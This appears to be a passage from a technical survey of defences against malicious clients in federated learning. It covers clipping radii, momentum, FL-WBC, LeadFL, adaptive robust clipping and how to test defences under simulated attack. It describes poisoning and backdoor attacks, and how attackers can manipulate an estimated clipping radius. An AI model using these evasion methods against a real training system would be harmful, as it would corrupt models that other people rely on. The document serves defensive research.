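A simplified example shows where the expression comes from. Suppose an honest gradient is usually 0 but takes the value σ/√δ with probability δ. Its variance is close to σ² and its mean is σ√δ. Now suppose honest gradients are always 0, and a fraction δ of the clients are malicious and send σ/√δ. The server receives about the same collection of numbers in both cases, but the correct average is σ√δ in the first and 0 in the second. Any estimate the server chooses will therefore be wrong by at least σ√δ/2 in one of them. An error of that order in the gradient moves the model by about σ√δ/μ, which increases the loss by an amount of order δσ²/μ.

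In the first case, a different set of clients sends the large values every round, and in the second, the same clients always send them. A server can only tell the two cases apart if information about each client carries over from one round to the next.

### Momentum and centred clipping

Karimireddy and colleagues' method stores that information in two places. Each client keeps a running average of its gradients, called momentum, and the server keeps the direction of its last update to the model.

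1. The server sends the current model w to the clients.
2. Each honest client computes a gradient gᵢ on a small batch of its data and updates its momentum, mᵢ ← (1 − β) · gᵢ + β · mᵢ. It sends mᵢ to the server.
3. The server takes the previous round's combined momentum v as a reference point. It subtracts v from every message, clips each difference to norm τ, averages the clipped differences and adds v back:

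   v ← v + [clip(m₁ − v) + … + clip(mₙ − v)] / n.

4. The server moves the model to w − ηv. (The sign is negative because clients here send gradients, which point uphill.)

The momentum factor β lies between 0 and 1. If a client's gradient noise is independent from round to round, momentum eventually multiplies the noise's variance by (1 − β)/(1 + β), which is about 5% for β = 0.9. A constant push doesn't shrink, because the weights in the running average add up to 1. For example, if honest noise has a standard deviation of 1 and a malicious client adds a steady 0.3, the push is 0.3 standard deviations without momentum, 1.3 with β = 0.9, and 4.2 with β = 0.99, at which point it becomes hard to hide.

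Step 3 is called centred clipping. It penalises an update only for differing from the previous direction, whereas ordinary clipping measures distance from zero and so penalises every large update, even when all the clients send similar updates. The difference matters most early in training, when honest gradients are large and similar.

Centring loses its advantage near the end of training, because the model can only settle where v is zero, and there centred clipping is the same as ordinary clipping. The final displacement is still δτ/(μ(1 − δ)) if honest messages are within the radius. Any improvement must come from a smaller τ, which momentum makes possible by bringing honest messages closer together. Karimireddy and colleagues multiply τ by 1 − β in their experiments, which lowers the limit on the displacement tenfold for β = 0.9.

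### What the theorems guarantee

The guarantee for centred clipping starts with a single round. Suppose the honest messages are independent draws from one distribution, the expected squared distance between any two of them is at most ρ², and δ is at most 0.1. If the server repeats the clipping step l times within the round, the expected squared distance between v and the honest average is at most

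3 · (9.7δ)ˡ · D + 4000 · δρ²,

where D is the expected squared distance at the start. No rule can achieve an error much below δρ² in general, so the second term has the best possible form.

However, the constant is too large for the bound to be useful numerically. At δ = 0.1 the second term is 400ρ², which allows an error of 20ρ, while a randomly chosen honest message is typically within about ρ of the honest average. The first term shrinks by only 3% per repetition. Karimireddy and colleagues acknowledge that they did not try to optimise these constants.

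A second theorem covers the whole run. With momentum and a suitable aggregation rule, the squared length of the gradient, averaged over T rounds, is at most of order

√( (σ²/T) · (1/n + δ) ).

This goes to zero as T grows, so the method escapes the permanent error of servers without memory. The proof allows non-convex losses, including those of neural networks, but it requires several conditions:

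- The loss is smooth, meaning that its gradient changes only gradually, and it has a lower bound.
- Every honest client's gradient is an unbiased estimate of the same overall gradient, with variance at most σ².
- The same clients are malicious throughout the run.
- The server step and the momentum factor follow a schedule that depends on σ, δ and T.

Under this bound, extra clients help less than they would without an attack. With δ = 0.1, going from 20 clients to 2,000 reduces the bound by only 18%, compared with 90% if no clients were malicious. The bound also applies to the gradient, not the model's position. In a flat direction, the honest gradient is zero wherever the attackers push the model, so even a bound of zero would not rule out a backdoor. Karimireddy and colleagues treat backdoors as a separate problem.

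The requirement that the same clients stay malicious is essential, because the lower bound for servers without memory would apply to every method if attackers could control a different set of clients in every round. Like RSA, momentum needs clients that return and keep their own state between rounds.

### Tests, and data that differ between clients

In the main experiments, 25 clients trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 with identically distributed data. Five clients were malicious in most tests, and 11 were in one. Momentum generally improved every aggregation rule, and centred clipping had the highest accuracy in almost all cases, often close to that of training without attackers. Its accuracy barely changed when Karimireddy and colleagues varied the clipping radius τ from 0.1 to 1,000 without momentum, which makes τ easier to choose. But a radius of 1,000 would clip very little, so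 these tests probably measure resistance to small, hidden manipulations better than resistance to large updates.

Another test used digit images and no attackers. Each class was half as common as the one before it, and every client computed its gradient from a single image. Models trained with the coordinate-wise median, the geometric median or Krum learned only the two most common classes and stopped at 75% accuracy. Those trained with centred clipping or the trimmed mean did not stall there, because these methods don't discard everything far from the middle.

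The main obstacle to using these results in federated learning is the assumption that all honest clients share one data distribution. *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* calls this assumption, which most such methods make, "very unrealistic in practice". Momentum averages away noise that changes from round to round, but not heterogeneity, because a client with unusual data sends unusual gradients every round.

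In the running example, all the spread comes from heterogeneity, so momentum doesn't bring the two honest groups closer. With τ = 3, momentum and centred clipping settle at w = 0.667, the same point as clipping alone. The server can't safely reduce τ either, because a smaller threshold would start clipping the smaller group.

Özfatura and colleagues argue more directly that centred clipping gives a false sense of security, because attackers can also use the training history to get past it. In their image-classification tests, an attack designed to defeat centred clipping lowered accuracy by up to 33%, and it also worked against other robust rules. Good results against attacks that ignore the server's memory are therefore weak evidence that a defence will withstand attacks that exploit that memory. The researchers propose a modified defence in response.

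### What remains after an attack stops

When the malicious clients start sending zero, the term ηδτ disappears from the recursion and the displacement shrinks by the factor 1 − ημ(1 − δ) each round. In the running example, it halves about every 7 rounds. Halving takes 77 rounds with a curvature of 0.1 and 770 with 0.01, and with zero curvature the displacement never shrinks. Removing the malicious clients barely speeds this up, since it only changes 1 − δ to 1. Limiting updates doesn't help at this stage because the malicious updates are already zero.

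*FL-WBC* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2021) studies this leftover displacement in neural networks. It estimates that each step of honest local training multiplies the displacement by I − ηH, where η is the client's learning rate, I is the identity matrix and H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the client's loss. This factor is the many-parameter version of 1 − ημ and is based on an approximation that holds for small displacements. If H maps the displacement to zero, honest training leaves it unchanged.

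Their measurements on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing images, fit this explanation. They multiplied the displacement from each attack by the next round's Hessians and averaged the result. For the first attack, in round 5, the value was 3.56 and the attack's effect faded rapidly. For the nine later attacks, the value was between 0.00 and 0.07 and the effect persisted until the next attack. When they changed the attack to favour flat directions, its effect lasted longer. In most steps, more than 60% of the Hessian's entries were zero, so there were many flat directions.

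### Adding noise where the loss is flat

The FL-WBC ("White Blood Cell for Federated Learning") defence changes how honest clients train in every local step after the first.

1. It takes an ordinary gradient step.
2. For each parameter, it compares the size of this step with that of the previous one and divides the difference by the learning rate. A small result suggests that the loss is nearly flat for that parameter.
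3. It draws a random number for each parameter from a Laplace distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation s.
4. Wherever the random number is at least as large in absolute value as the result from step 2, the client adds the random number, times the learning rate, to the parameter.

Most of the noise therefore goes into parameters that honest data hardly constrain, and the client needs extra memory only for two earlier copies of the model.

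Sun and colleagues tested this with 100 clients, five of them malicious. Ten clients took part in each round. In a random tenth of the rounds, all five malicious clients joined five honest ones and tried to make the model misclassify one or ten chosen images. The table compares FL-WBC with a defence that clips gradients and adds noise to every parameter. Recovery means the model mostly stops giving the attackers' answers. The percentages are the accuracy lost on the main task.

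| Images attacked | Honest clients' data | FL-WBC | Clipping and noise everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | Similar | Recovers in 1 round, loss under 5% | Takes more than 5 rounds at the same loss |
| One | Different | Recovers within 5 rounds, loss under 5% | Takes more than 10 rounds at the same loss |
| Ten | Similar | Recovers in 1 round, loss under 3% | Needs a loss of over 9% to match |
| Ten | Different | Recovers in 1 round, loss under 10% | Needs a loss of about 40% to match |

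The median and the trimmed mean had not removed the effect of the one-image attack after ten rounds. The median needed five to eight rounds to recover from the ten-image attack. When combined with FL-WBC, the median recovered from the one-image attack in one round with similar data and in at most five with different data, and accuracy fell by less than 7%.

These are large improvements, but the model is still compromised until it recovers. If attacks occur in a tenth of all rounds and each affects the model for five rounds, the model is compromised about 41% of the time. The losses in the table are also bigger than the "nearly no accuracy drop" that Sun and colleagues claim in their summary.

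The theory behind the method is weaker than the experiments. In a perfectly flat direction, clients would add the same noise with or without an earlier attack, so the noise can't reduce the average displacement the attack caused. The noise probably works by scattering the model enough to disrupt the precise change that produced the attackers' answer. The robustness guarantee avoids this difficulty by assuming that noise makes the Hessian "nearly full-rank", meaning it leaves almost no flat directions. The separate proof that training still converges assumes that every honest client's loss is strongly convex, which rules out flat directions, so an attack's effect would fade even without the defence.

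### Shortening the effect with a training penalty

Zhu, Roos and Chen (2023), in *LeadFL*, replace the noise with an extra term in honest clients' local training. They describe the term's purpose as making the Hessian vanish, but a zero Hessian would preserve the damage, because the factor I − ηH would equal I. The whole factor must be close to zero, which is presumably what they mean. In one dimension, the factor is zero when the curvature is 1/η, and a single honest step then erases the displacement.

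LeadFL targets bursty attacks, in which the number of malicious clients varies greatly between rounds. In Sun and colleagues' test, malicious clients make up half of some rounds and none of the others. Bursts affect clipping less than they affect voting or a median. The limit ηδτ is proportional to the malicious fraction δ, so in a flat direction ten rounds with 5% malicious clients allow the same total push as one round with 50% and nine with none. A vote or a median can withstand 5% in every round but fail in the round with 50%, where the attackers can sway the majority.

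Zhu and colleagues combine their training term with existing defences on the server. They report that this often cut the success rate of backdoors from more than 75% to less than 10%, whether or not clients had similar data. Accuracy on the main task always fell less than with other client-side defences, which suggests an improvement on adding noise. All the results for FL-WBC and LeadFL come from the teams that designed them. Both methods also depend on honest clients running the modified training in enough rounds after an attack, and neither limits what a malicious client can send in the next round.

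## Setting the limit and calculating the loss of accuracy

Clipping does limit what a malicious client can send in the next round, and the limit gets tighter as the radius τ gets smaller. But a small radius has a price, even when nobody attacks:

- The server shortens honest updates longer than τ. This changes their average, so training settles at a different model.
- Training takes longer. The model moves by at most ητ per round, so a starting model at distance R from a good one needs at least R/(ητ) rounds.
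- Clients with unusual data tend to send the longest updates, so they lose the most weight in the average.

Extra rounds only cost time, whereas the distortion and the lost weight remain however long training runs. (A linear rule adds the gap between it and the best function of the reported data.)

### The best radius in the running example

The two malicious clients do the most damage when both send −τ, which pushes the model away from the smaller honest group. Training settles where the 20 clipped updates sum to zero. The twelve clients in the larger group send −w, which stays within the radius. The other six send 3 − w, and the result depends on whether the server clips these updates.

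If it does, each of the six sends τ. The sum is −12w + 6τ − 2τ, so the model settles at w = τ/3, which is 1 − τ/3 from the honest optimum. This case applies when 3 − τ/3 ≥ τ, or τ ≤ 2.25.

If it doesn't, the sum is −12w + 6(3 − w) − 2τ, and the model settles at 1 − τ/9, a distance of τ/9. This case applies when τ ≥ 2.25.

The worst-case distance is therefore the larger of 1 − τ/3 and τ/9. An upward push never takes the model further from the optimum. The best radius is **τ = 2.25**, where the two expressions are equal, the distance is 0.25 and the suboptimality is about 0.031. The last two columns give the average loss of each honest group under attack. With neither an attack nor clipping, these losses are 2 for the group of six clients and 0.5 for the group of twelve.

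| Radius τ | Suboptimality without attack | Suboptimality under attack | Loss of the six | Loss of the twelve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.222 | 3.56 | 0.06 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.056 | 2.72 | 0.22 |
| 2.25 | 0 | 0.031 | 2.53 | 0.28 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.056 | 2.72 | 0.22 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.617 | 4.84 | 0.01 |

The best radius is a little larger than 2, the length of the longest honest update at the optimum. The attack pulls the model down, which lengthens the updates of the six clients, and the radius must be large enough for these longer updates to counteract the attack. A radius that is slightly too large also does less harm than one that is slightly too small. Raising τ from 2.25 to 2.75 adds 0.06 to the worst-case distance, while lowering it to 1.75 adds 0.17.

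With τ = 1 and no attack, the model settles at 0.5 and the suboptimality is 0.125. The loss for the six clients rises from 2 to 3.13, while the loss for the twelve falls from 0.5 to 0.13. A server that measured only average loss would miss most of the harm to the smaller group.

A small radius can also greatly slow training if the starting model is poor. Suppose the model starts 100 away from the optimum and the malicious clients send zero. Without clipping, the model comes within 1 of the optimum after 49 rounds, because each round removes 9% of the remaining distance. With τ = 2.25, each round moves the model by at most 0.225, so it needs at least 440 rounds.

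### How much bias clipping can cause

Koloskova, Hendrikx and Stich (2023), in *Revisiting Gradient Clipping*, worked out how large the distortion can be for any radius. They study training that clips one randomly drawn gradient per step. If we treat each honest client as one possible draw, their bias is the same as the bias of a server that clips and averages all honest clients. After T steps, the smallest expected gradient norm along the way is at most of order

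min(σ, σ²/τ) + σ · √(η(L₀ + τL₁)) + √(F/(ηT)) + F/(ηTτ).

F is the starting loss minus the lowest possible loss. The result requires the following:

- The random gradients are correct on average and have variance at most σ².
- The curvature is at most L₀ plus L₁ times the length of the gradient. The loss doesn't have to be convex.
- The step size η is at most 1/(9(L₀ + τL₁)).

More steps remove the terms that contain F, and a smaller step size reduces the term with the square root of η. Neither change affects the bias from clipping, min(σ, σ²/τ). Koloskova and colleagues also prove that the general bound cannot be improved except by constant factors.

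The proof uses a problem with two groups, much like the running example. Suppose 99% of honest clients have best value 0 and 1% have best value 2τ. The average best value is 0.02τ. Clipping halves the rare group's updates, so the model settles at about 0.01τ, an error of about 0.01τ. The variance σ² of the updates is about 0.04τ², so the error is about σ²/(4τ), in line with the theorem.

For a particular set of clients, the actual bias can be much smaller than the bias term. In the running example, σ² is 2, so the bias term is 1 at τ = 2, but the actual bias is zero because no honest update at the optimum is longer than 2. With the lengths of honest updates, the server can therefore choose a better radius than with their variance alone.

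Sampling more clients doesn't remove the bias. Koloskova and colleagues extend their analysis to batches in which every gradient is clipped separately, and find that a larger batch reduces only the noise. Their experiments, which include logistic regression on a standard dataset, are consistent with this. A smaller step size brought the gradient closer to zero without clipping, but not with it.

Clipping a single exact gradient causes no bias, since it changes only the length of the step, and the gradient eventually becomes too short to be clipped. Koloskova and colleagues note, however, that federated clipping is biased even when every client computes an exact gradient, because clients with different data have different gradients at the optimum.

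### The error that heterogeneity makes unavoidable

Some error remains however well the server chooses τ. Suppose 18 of 20 clients report a best value of 0 and the other two report 4.5. If those two are lying, the optimum for the honest clients is 0. If they are honest and two of the other 18 are lying, it is 2 × 4.5/18 = 0.5. The server receives the same reports in both cases, so any model it picks is at least 0.25 away from the optimum in one of them.

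The variance of the honest updates is 2 in the second case, as in the running example. The calculation is an instance of a general lower bound, which Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2024), in *The Vital Role of Gradient Clipping in Byzantine-Resilient Distributed Learning*, restate from earlier work. It covers every set of honest clients whose gradients have an average squared distance from their mean of at most

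G² + B² · ‖mean gradient‖².

G measures how much honest clients disagree at the optimum, and B how much their disagreement grows away from it. For any method, there is a problem of this kind on which the expected squared length of the final gradient is at least

¼ · G² · f/(n − (2 + B²)f).

With n = 20, f = 2, G² = 2 and B = 0, this is 0.0625, or 0.25 squared. Clipping with τ = 2.25 gives the same worst-case distance of 0.25 in the running example, but only because the radius suits that example. If the two clients at 4.5 were honest and the malicious clients pushed the model down, the same radius would leave the model at 0, 0.5 from the optimum.

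The bound also limits how many malicious clients any method can tolerate. Their fraction must stay below the breakdown point, 1/(2 + B²), which is one half if B is 0 and one sixth if B is 2.

Forcing clients to compute their updates honestly doesn't remove this error. In the example, the liars could run the training code correctly on false data that honest clients might also have. Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relevance of Byzantine Robust Optimization Against Data Poisoning*, prove that data poisoning alone can cause a suboptimality of order

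(f/n) · ζ²/μ,

where ζ² limits the average squared distance of honest gradients from their mean. They also show that momentum with a trimmed mean achieves this order even against clients that send arbitrary updates. Their results assume smooth losses and a condition that is weaker than strong convexity, with μ playing the role of the curvature. (The error in RSA's guarantee grows faster, with f².)

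Farhadkhani and colleagues also consider the case where every client holds a few corrupt examples. If b of each client's m examples are corrupt, the corrupt examples add an error of order (b/m) · σ²/μ, where σ² is the variance of gradients within a client. Corrupt data therefore does more damage when it is concentrated in a few clients, provided clients differ more from each other than examples within a client do.

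### Deriving the heterogeneity instead of assuming it

The constants G and B are hard to use because the server can't observe them. Toso, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *On the Gradient Heterogeneity Dynamics of Adversarially Robust Federated Regression*, derive them from a statistical model. In their version of linear regression, each honest client has its own true coefficients and draws a fresh batch of s examples every round. They find that

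- G² is of order Γ plus a noise term proportional to 1/s, where Γ is the average squared distance between two honest clients' true coefficients, and
- B² is of order 1/s, apart from logarithmic factors.

Larger batches therefore reduce B, and the breakdown point approaches one half. The error that remains after many rounds with very large batches is of order κΓ, where κ is the aggregation rule's robustness coefficient. A rule has coefficient κ if, for every set of n − f updates, the squared distance between the rule's output and the set's average is at most κ times the set's variance. No rule can have κ below f/(n − 2f), which is 0.125 in the running example.

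Earlier guarantees required κB² < 1, which restricts the choice of rule when B is large. Toso and colleagues replace this condition with a minimum batch size but do not specify its constants. They extend the result to nonlinear regression under additional assumptions, including that derivatives are bounded and that all honest clients' inputs have the same distribution.

Part of the improvement comes from assuming that, for linear regression, every honest client's features are uncorrelated and have variance 1. With unlimited data, all honest losses then have the same curvature, as in the running example, so B falls to zero. If one hospital's measurements varied much more than another's, their gradients would differ more as the model got further from the optimum, whatever the batch size. The requirement of fresh data every round is also unrealistic for a client with a fixed dataset.

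### Misjudging the number of malicious clients

Nobody observes f, so the server has to plan for some number f̂. Chen, Zhang and Huang (2025), in *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning*, study what happens when this number is wrong. If f̂ is too low, a rule that is robust against f̂ malicious clients can have an unlimited error, and the trimmed mean is an example. If f̂ is at least f, the squared error of any such rule can reach

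f̂/(n − f − f̂)

times the variance of the honest updates. One combination of existing rules always stays within 84 times this value. With 20 clients, two of them malicious, the expression is 0.125 when the server plans for two and 1 when it plans for nine. The extra caution multiplies the lower bound on the squared error by eight.

Clipping is less sensitive in the running example. With 18 honest clients and f malicious ones, the two earlier cases give distances of 1 − (6 − f)τ/12 and fτ/18, so the best radius is 36/(18 − f) for f below 6. The table compares the worst-case suboptimality of clipping with that of a trimmed mean that discards the f̂ highest and f̂ lowest updates.

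| Planned for | Radius τ | Clipping: 0 malicious | Clipping: 2 | Clipping: 4 | Trimmed mean: 0 malicious | Trimmed mean: 2 | Trimmed mean: 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0 | 0.056 | 0.222 | 0 | no limit | no limit |
| 2 | 2.25 | 0 | 0.031 | 0.195 | 0.010 | 0.031 | no limit |
| 4 | 2.57 | 0 | 0.041 | 0.163 | 0.080 | 0.125 | 0.163 |

Clipping and the trimmed mean do equally well when the plan is right. When it is wrong, clipping loses little accuracy, while the trimmed mean either discards useful updates or lets malicious ones through. The comparison somewhat favors clipping, because these clipping radii rely on exact knowledge of the honest data.

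If the server samples clients, some rounds will have a higher malicious share than the population. Allouah, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2024), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, calculate how many clients a round needs. Let δ be the malicious fraction of the population and a the fraction that the server tolerates per round, with a between δ and one half. The malicious share stays within a in all T rounds with probability at least p if each sample contains at least

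ln(T/(1 − p)) / [a · ln(a/δ) + (1 − a) · ln((1 − a)/(1 − δ))]

clients. With δ = 0.1, 1,000 rounds and a probability of 99%, this is about 260 clients for a tolerance of 0.2, 75 for 0.3 and 37 for 0.4. A smaller sample thus forces the server to tolerate a larger fraction.

The remaining error in the analysis is of order a · (σ²/K + ζ²), where K is the number of local training steps. More local steps average out the noise within each client (σ²) but not the differences between clients (ζ²). As with bursty attacks, a single bad round matters more for a rule such as the trimmed mean than for clipping.

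### A procedure for choosing the radius

The calculation for the running example suggests a procedure for other systems.

1. Estimate the lengths of honest updates at a model that is already good, for instance with a group of trusted clients. At w = 1 in the example, twelve updates have length 1 and six have length 2.
2. Repeat this for earlier stages of training, when honest updates are usually longer. A radius that suits the first rounds may be far too loose at the end, so it may be worth lowering τ in stages.
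3. Choose the malicious fraction to tolerate, with a margin if the server samples clients.
4. For each candidate radius, estimate the error without an attack. Clip the honest updates from step 1 and average them. Then divide the length of the average by the curvature times the fraction of honest clients whose updates remain unclipped. For τ = 1, the average is (−12 + 6)/18 = −0.333 and two thirds remain unclipped, so the error is 0.5.
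5. Add the effect of an attack in the same direction, which is fτ divided by the curvature times the number of unclipped honest clients. For τ = 1, this adds 2/12 = 0.167 and gives a total of 0.667.
6. Check whether the attack causes the server to clip more honest clients. If so, repeat the calculation or increase τ.
7. Compare R/(ητ) with the number of rounds available, look at the loss of each group of clients separately, and revise τ if either is unacceptable.

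Step 6 is easy to forget. Skipping it for τ = 2 gives a displacement of 0.22 instead of 0.33, the same error that the formula for accumulated pushes gave earlier. To leave the six clients unclipped even under attack, τ must be at least 2 + τ/9, which again gives a minimum of 2.25.

Lowering τ, the limit on the size of each update, late in training works because honest clients gradually reverse the changes attackers made to the model earlier. They don't reverse changes in flat directions, where the loss barely varies, so in those directions the early value of τ matters as much as the late one.

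For a neural network, the curvature varies between directions and during training, so steps 4 and 5 give rough estimates at best. A designer can use these estimates to narrow down the candidate limits, then compare the remaining ones in simulated attacks.

### Fixed, median-based and adaptive radii

Allouah and colleagues prove that a robust rule loses its guarantee if the server first clips updates to a fixed radius τ. Suppose all honest clients send the same update, of length 2τ. Their variance is zero, so a rule with any finite κ must return exactly this update. But the server has already clipped it to length τ, so the rule returns an update half as long as it should be, an error that no finite κ allows.

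In the counterexample, the step still has the right direction, so clipping only slows training. The proof also does not affect the one-round limit ηδτ on influence. A fixed radius does lasting harm when it clips some honest clients and not others.

Setting the radius in each round to the median length of all updates instead performs badly in the running example. The twelve clients of the larger group are a majority, so the median length is w, the length of their updates. After clipping, the six clients of the smaller group can pull the model up with a total of at most 6w, against 12w from the larger group, so the model drifts to 0. The suboptimality is 0.5, even without an attack.

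Allouah and colleagues propose Adaptive Robust Clipping, or ARC. In each round, the server

1. sorts the updates by length,
2. calculates k = 2(f/n)(n − f), rounded down, and
3. clips the k longest updates to the length of the next longest.

They prove that ARC increases a rule's robustness coefficient κ by at most 2f/(n − 2f), so κ at most triples. The proof works because ARC always clips fewer than n − f updates, so at least one honest update keeps its full length. If all honest clients send the same update, ARC leaves it unchanged, which avoids the counterexample. The output is never longer than the longest honest update, provided the rule never returns anything longer than its longest input.

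With 20 clients and f = 2, k is 3. If both malicious clients send huge updates in the running example, ARC clips their updates and that of one of the six clients to the length of the next longest update, 3 − w. With plain averaging, training settles where −12w + 6(3 − w) − 2(3 − w) = 0, at w = 0.75. The radius there is 2.25, which is the best fixed radius, and ARC finds it using f but no information about the honest data. If the malicious clients send zero instead, training settles at the optimum.

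### Measured gains from an adaptive radius

Allouah and colleagues tested ARC on CIFAR-10 with 16 honest clients and one malicious client. Before aggregation, the server also replaced each update with the average of its nearest neighbours. The table shows accuracy in per cent under the worst of five attacks.

| Aggregation rule | Different data, no clipping | Different data, ARC | Very different data, no clipping | Very different data, ARC |
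|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trimmed mean | 51.6 | 67.8 | 40.7 | 60.5 |
| Geometric median | 41.2 | 67.0 | 16.0 | 60.0 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 43.4 | 69.4 | 13.7 | 62.7 |
| Multi-Krum | 50.9 | 68.7 | 40.5 | 59.9 |

Plain averaging without an attacker reached 76.5% and 70%, so ARC recovered most of the loss. ARC improved accuracy most when clients' data differed most. On handwritten digits, with ten honest clients whose classes barely overlapped and one malicious client, accuracy was about 15% without clipping and more than 85% with ARC. When clients had similar data and few were malicious, clipping made little difference.

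These figures are the highest accuracy each run reached during training. In real use, the best point to stop training may be unknown, so the final model could be less accurate. Two of the five attacks adjusted their strength every round to move the server's result as far as possible from the honest average, which makes the tests harder than usual. None of the five seems to have targeted the radius.

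Fixed radii were unreliable in the same study. On handwritten digits, a radius of 2 worked well when malicious clients reversed the sign of their updates, but training collapsed when they reversed the labels of their data. With three malicious clients out of 15, the same radius was the best of four fixed values, but with four malicious clients it gave less than 50% accuracy. A radius of 20 worked better when the data differed extremely between honest clients. ARC's radius fell as training progressed under every attack, which supports lowering τ over time.

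Allouah and colleagues also prove that ARC can beat the general lower bound, which allows any starting point, if training starts from a model at which honest gradients are small. But the theorem applies only when the fraction of malicious clients is within about 0.16% of the breakdown point, where the lower bound becomes very large. It therefore doesn't explain the gain with one malicious client out of 17. The experiments confirm that the starting model matters. Multiplying its parameters by five reduced accuracy to around 10% with or without ARC.

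### How attackers can influence an estimated radius

If the server calculates the radius from submitted updates, malicious clients can influence it. If the server used the average length, a single client could make the radius arbitrarily large by sending one enormous update. It is safer to use the length of the r-th shortest update. Then, as long as r is no larger than n − f, f malicious clients can move the radius only between the lengths of the (r − f)-th and the r-th shortest honest updates.

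Even this range can be too wide. Suppose the server in the running example uses the length of the 14th shortest of the 20 updates as the radius. If both malicious clients send huge updates, the radius is 3 − w, which is harmless. If they send zero instead, the twelve clients of the larger group take places 3 to 14, and the radius is w. The model then drifts to 0, as it does with the median. The malicious clients have caused a suboptimality of 0.5 with updates that don't move the model themselves, and a filter that looks for large updates would not detect them.

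Using the 19th shortest update would be worse still, because the malicious clients could send the two longest updates and so choose the radius themselves. Only ranks 15 to 18 are safe from both kinds of manipulation in this example, and ARC uses the 17th. That range depends on the size of the smaller honest group, which the server doesn't know.

Attackers can also raise an adaptive radius indirectly, by pushing the model away from the optimum so that honest updates get longer. Under ARC in the example, the radius grows from 2 to 2.25, which lets the attackers push harder. An upper limit on the radius would bound this growth. Adaptive rules also require the server to know the length of each update, which secure aggregation hides.

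### What clients with unusual data lose

In the running example, ARC works well because the smaller honest group has six members. Suppose instead that 15 honest clients have best value 0 and three have best value 6, which keeps the optimum at 1. If the malicious clients send zero, the three longest updates come from the clients with best value 6. ARC clips these three updates to length w, and the model drifts to 0. With a fixed radius of 2.25, the model would settle at 0.45. If four clients had best value 6, ARC would leave their updates unclipped.

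Real data probably show the same pattern in a milder form. Koloskova and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which under-represented classes had larger gradients, so clipping affected them more. The clients that lose influence may therefore be the ones the shared model already works worst for.

One response is to let such clients rely less on the shared model. Allouah, El Mrini and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Personalization in Federated Learning to Mitigate Adversarial Clients*, calculate how much weight a client should give it. In their simplest case, each client wants to know the true average of its own data. It combines an estimate from its own sample with the server's robust estimate, and the weight on the server's estimate that minimises their bound on the error is

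V/((1 + κ)V + D² + κΔ²).

V is the variance of the client's own estimate, multiplied by 1 − 1/(n − f). D is the distance between the client's true average and that of all honest clients, and Δ² is the average of D² over the honest clients.

For the running example, assume that each client's own estimate has variance 1 and that κ has its lowest possible value, 0.125. A client in the larger group should then give the shared estimate a weight of 41%, and one in the smaller group only 18%. Without malicious clients, κ could be zero and the weights would be 49% and 19%. In simulations with 600 clients, 150 of them malicious, the best weight halved the error compared with using a client's own data alone.

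## Testing constrained training under attack

The formulas for damage and lost accuracy are only rough guides for a neural network, so a designer also has to train the model under simulated attack. If such a test ends with 80% accuracy, it takes four training runs to separate the accuracy lost to the attack, the accuracy lost to the constraint, and the errors the model would have made anyway.

### Four runs for each constraint

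All four runs use the same starting model, division of data, random seeds and number of rounds.

1. Train with no attack and no constraint. This is the baseline.
2. Train with the constraint alone. The gap to the baseline is the constraint's cost, which honest clients pay even if nobody attacks.
3. Train with the attack alone. If this does no harm, the attack is too weak to test a defence.
4. Train with both. The gap to the constraint-only run is the damage the attack can still do.

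In the runs without an attack, the malicious clients can either send an update of zero, which matches the definition of influence, or train honestly. The choice affects the results, so the tester should report it.

In the running example, let both malicious clients send −100 in every round and compare two clipping radii. The table shows the final suboptimality.

| Training run | τ = 1 | τ = 6 |
|---|---|---|
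| No attack, no clipping | 0 | 0 |
| Clipping alone | 0.125 | 0 |
| Attack alone | 61.7 | 61.7 |
| Attack and clipping | 0.222 | 0.222 |

Both radii leave the model at w = 1/3 under attack, so a test that reported only the last row would make them look equal. But only τ = 1 harms the model when there is no attack.

Constraint-only runs can also rule out a defence without simulating an attack. In *Back to the Drawing Board*, Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2022) trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 with 1,000 clients whose data differed. Without attackers, norm clipping matched the 86.6% accuracy of plain averaging. Accuracy was 64.1% with CRFL, 46.9% with Krum, 35.6% with RSA and 35.1% with majority voting on signs. Better tuning might narrow some of these gaps, but it is hard to justify a defence that lowers accuracy by 50 percentage points when there is no attacker.

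### What to vary and what to measure

One setting isn't enough, because a limit that works in one system can fail in another.

| What to vary | Values worth trying | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious fraction δ | The expected value and several times as much | Nobody can observe it |
| Clipping radius τ | From below the typical length of honest updates to well above the longest | The best value depends on the data and the attack |
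| Heterogeneity | The real division of data and a more uneven one | Clipping costs more when clients differ |
| Client sampling | The real sample size, drawn from a realistic population | It determines how often attackers take part |
| Number of rounds | At least as many as in real training | Small pushes can add up |

The runs without an attack don't depend on the malicious fraction δ if the malicious clients train honestly in them, and the runs without clipping don't depend on the radius τ. Testing four radii and three malicious fractions therefore takes 20 runs per random seed: one baseline, four with clipping alone, three with the attack alone and twelve with both.

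For backdoors, the tester should also measure how often the model gives the attackers' answer on the inputs they chose. This matters in the attack-free runs too, since an honest model sometimes gives that answer by mistake. Combining this rate with general accuracy in one score hides too much. The benchmark by Zhang and colleagues includes such a score, which divides accuracy under attack by accuracy without it, adds 1 and subtracts the attack's success rate. A model that keeps all its accuracy but obeys the backdoor half the time scores 1.5. So does a model that loses half its accuracy and has no backdoor. (The benchmark also gives the two measures separately.)

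Training should continue after the attack stops, until accuracy and backdoor success return to their levels in the constraint-only run or it becomes clear that they won't. Attackers can also pause and resume. In *EnCAgg*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) consider malicious clients that decide in each round whether to attack or behave honestly, so in some rounds none of them attack and in others all of them do. Behaving honestly doesn't help them against a fixed radius, which doesn't depend on past behaviour, but it could help against a defence that builds up trust in clients or adjusts its radius.

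### How often the server samples an attacker

When a server samples a few clients from a large population, many rounds contain no attacker. If 1% of clients are malicious and the server picks 50, the probability that all 50 are honest is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.605, so about 39% of rounds include at least one malicious client. Roughly three quarters of those rounds include exactly one, which is 2% of the sampled clients and twice the rate in the population.

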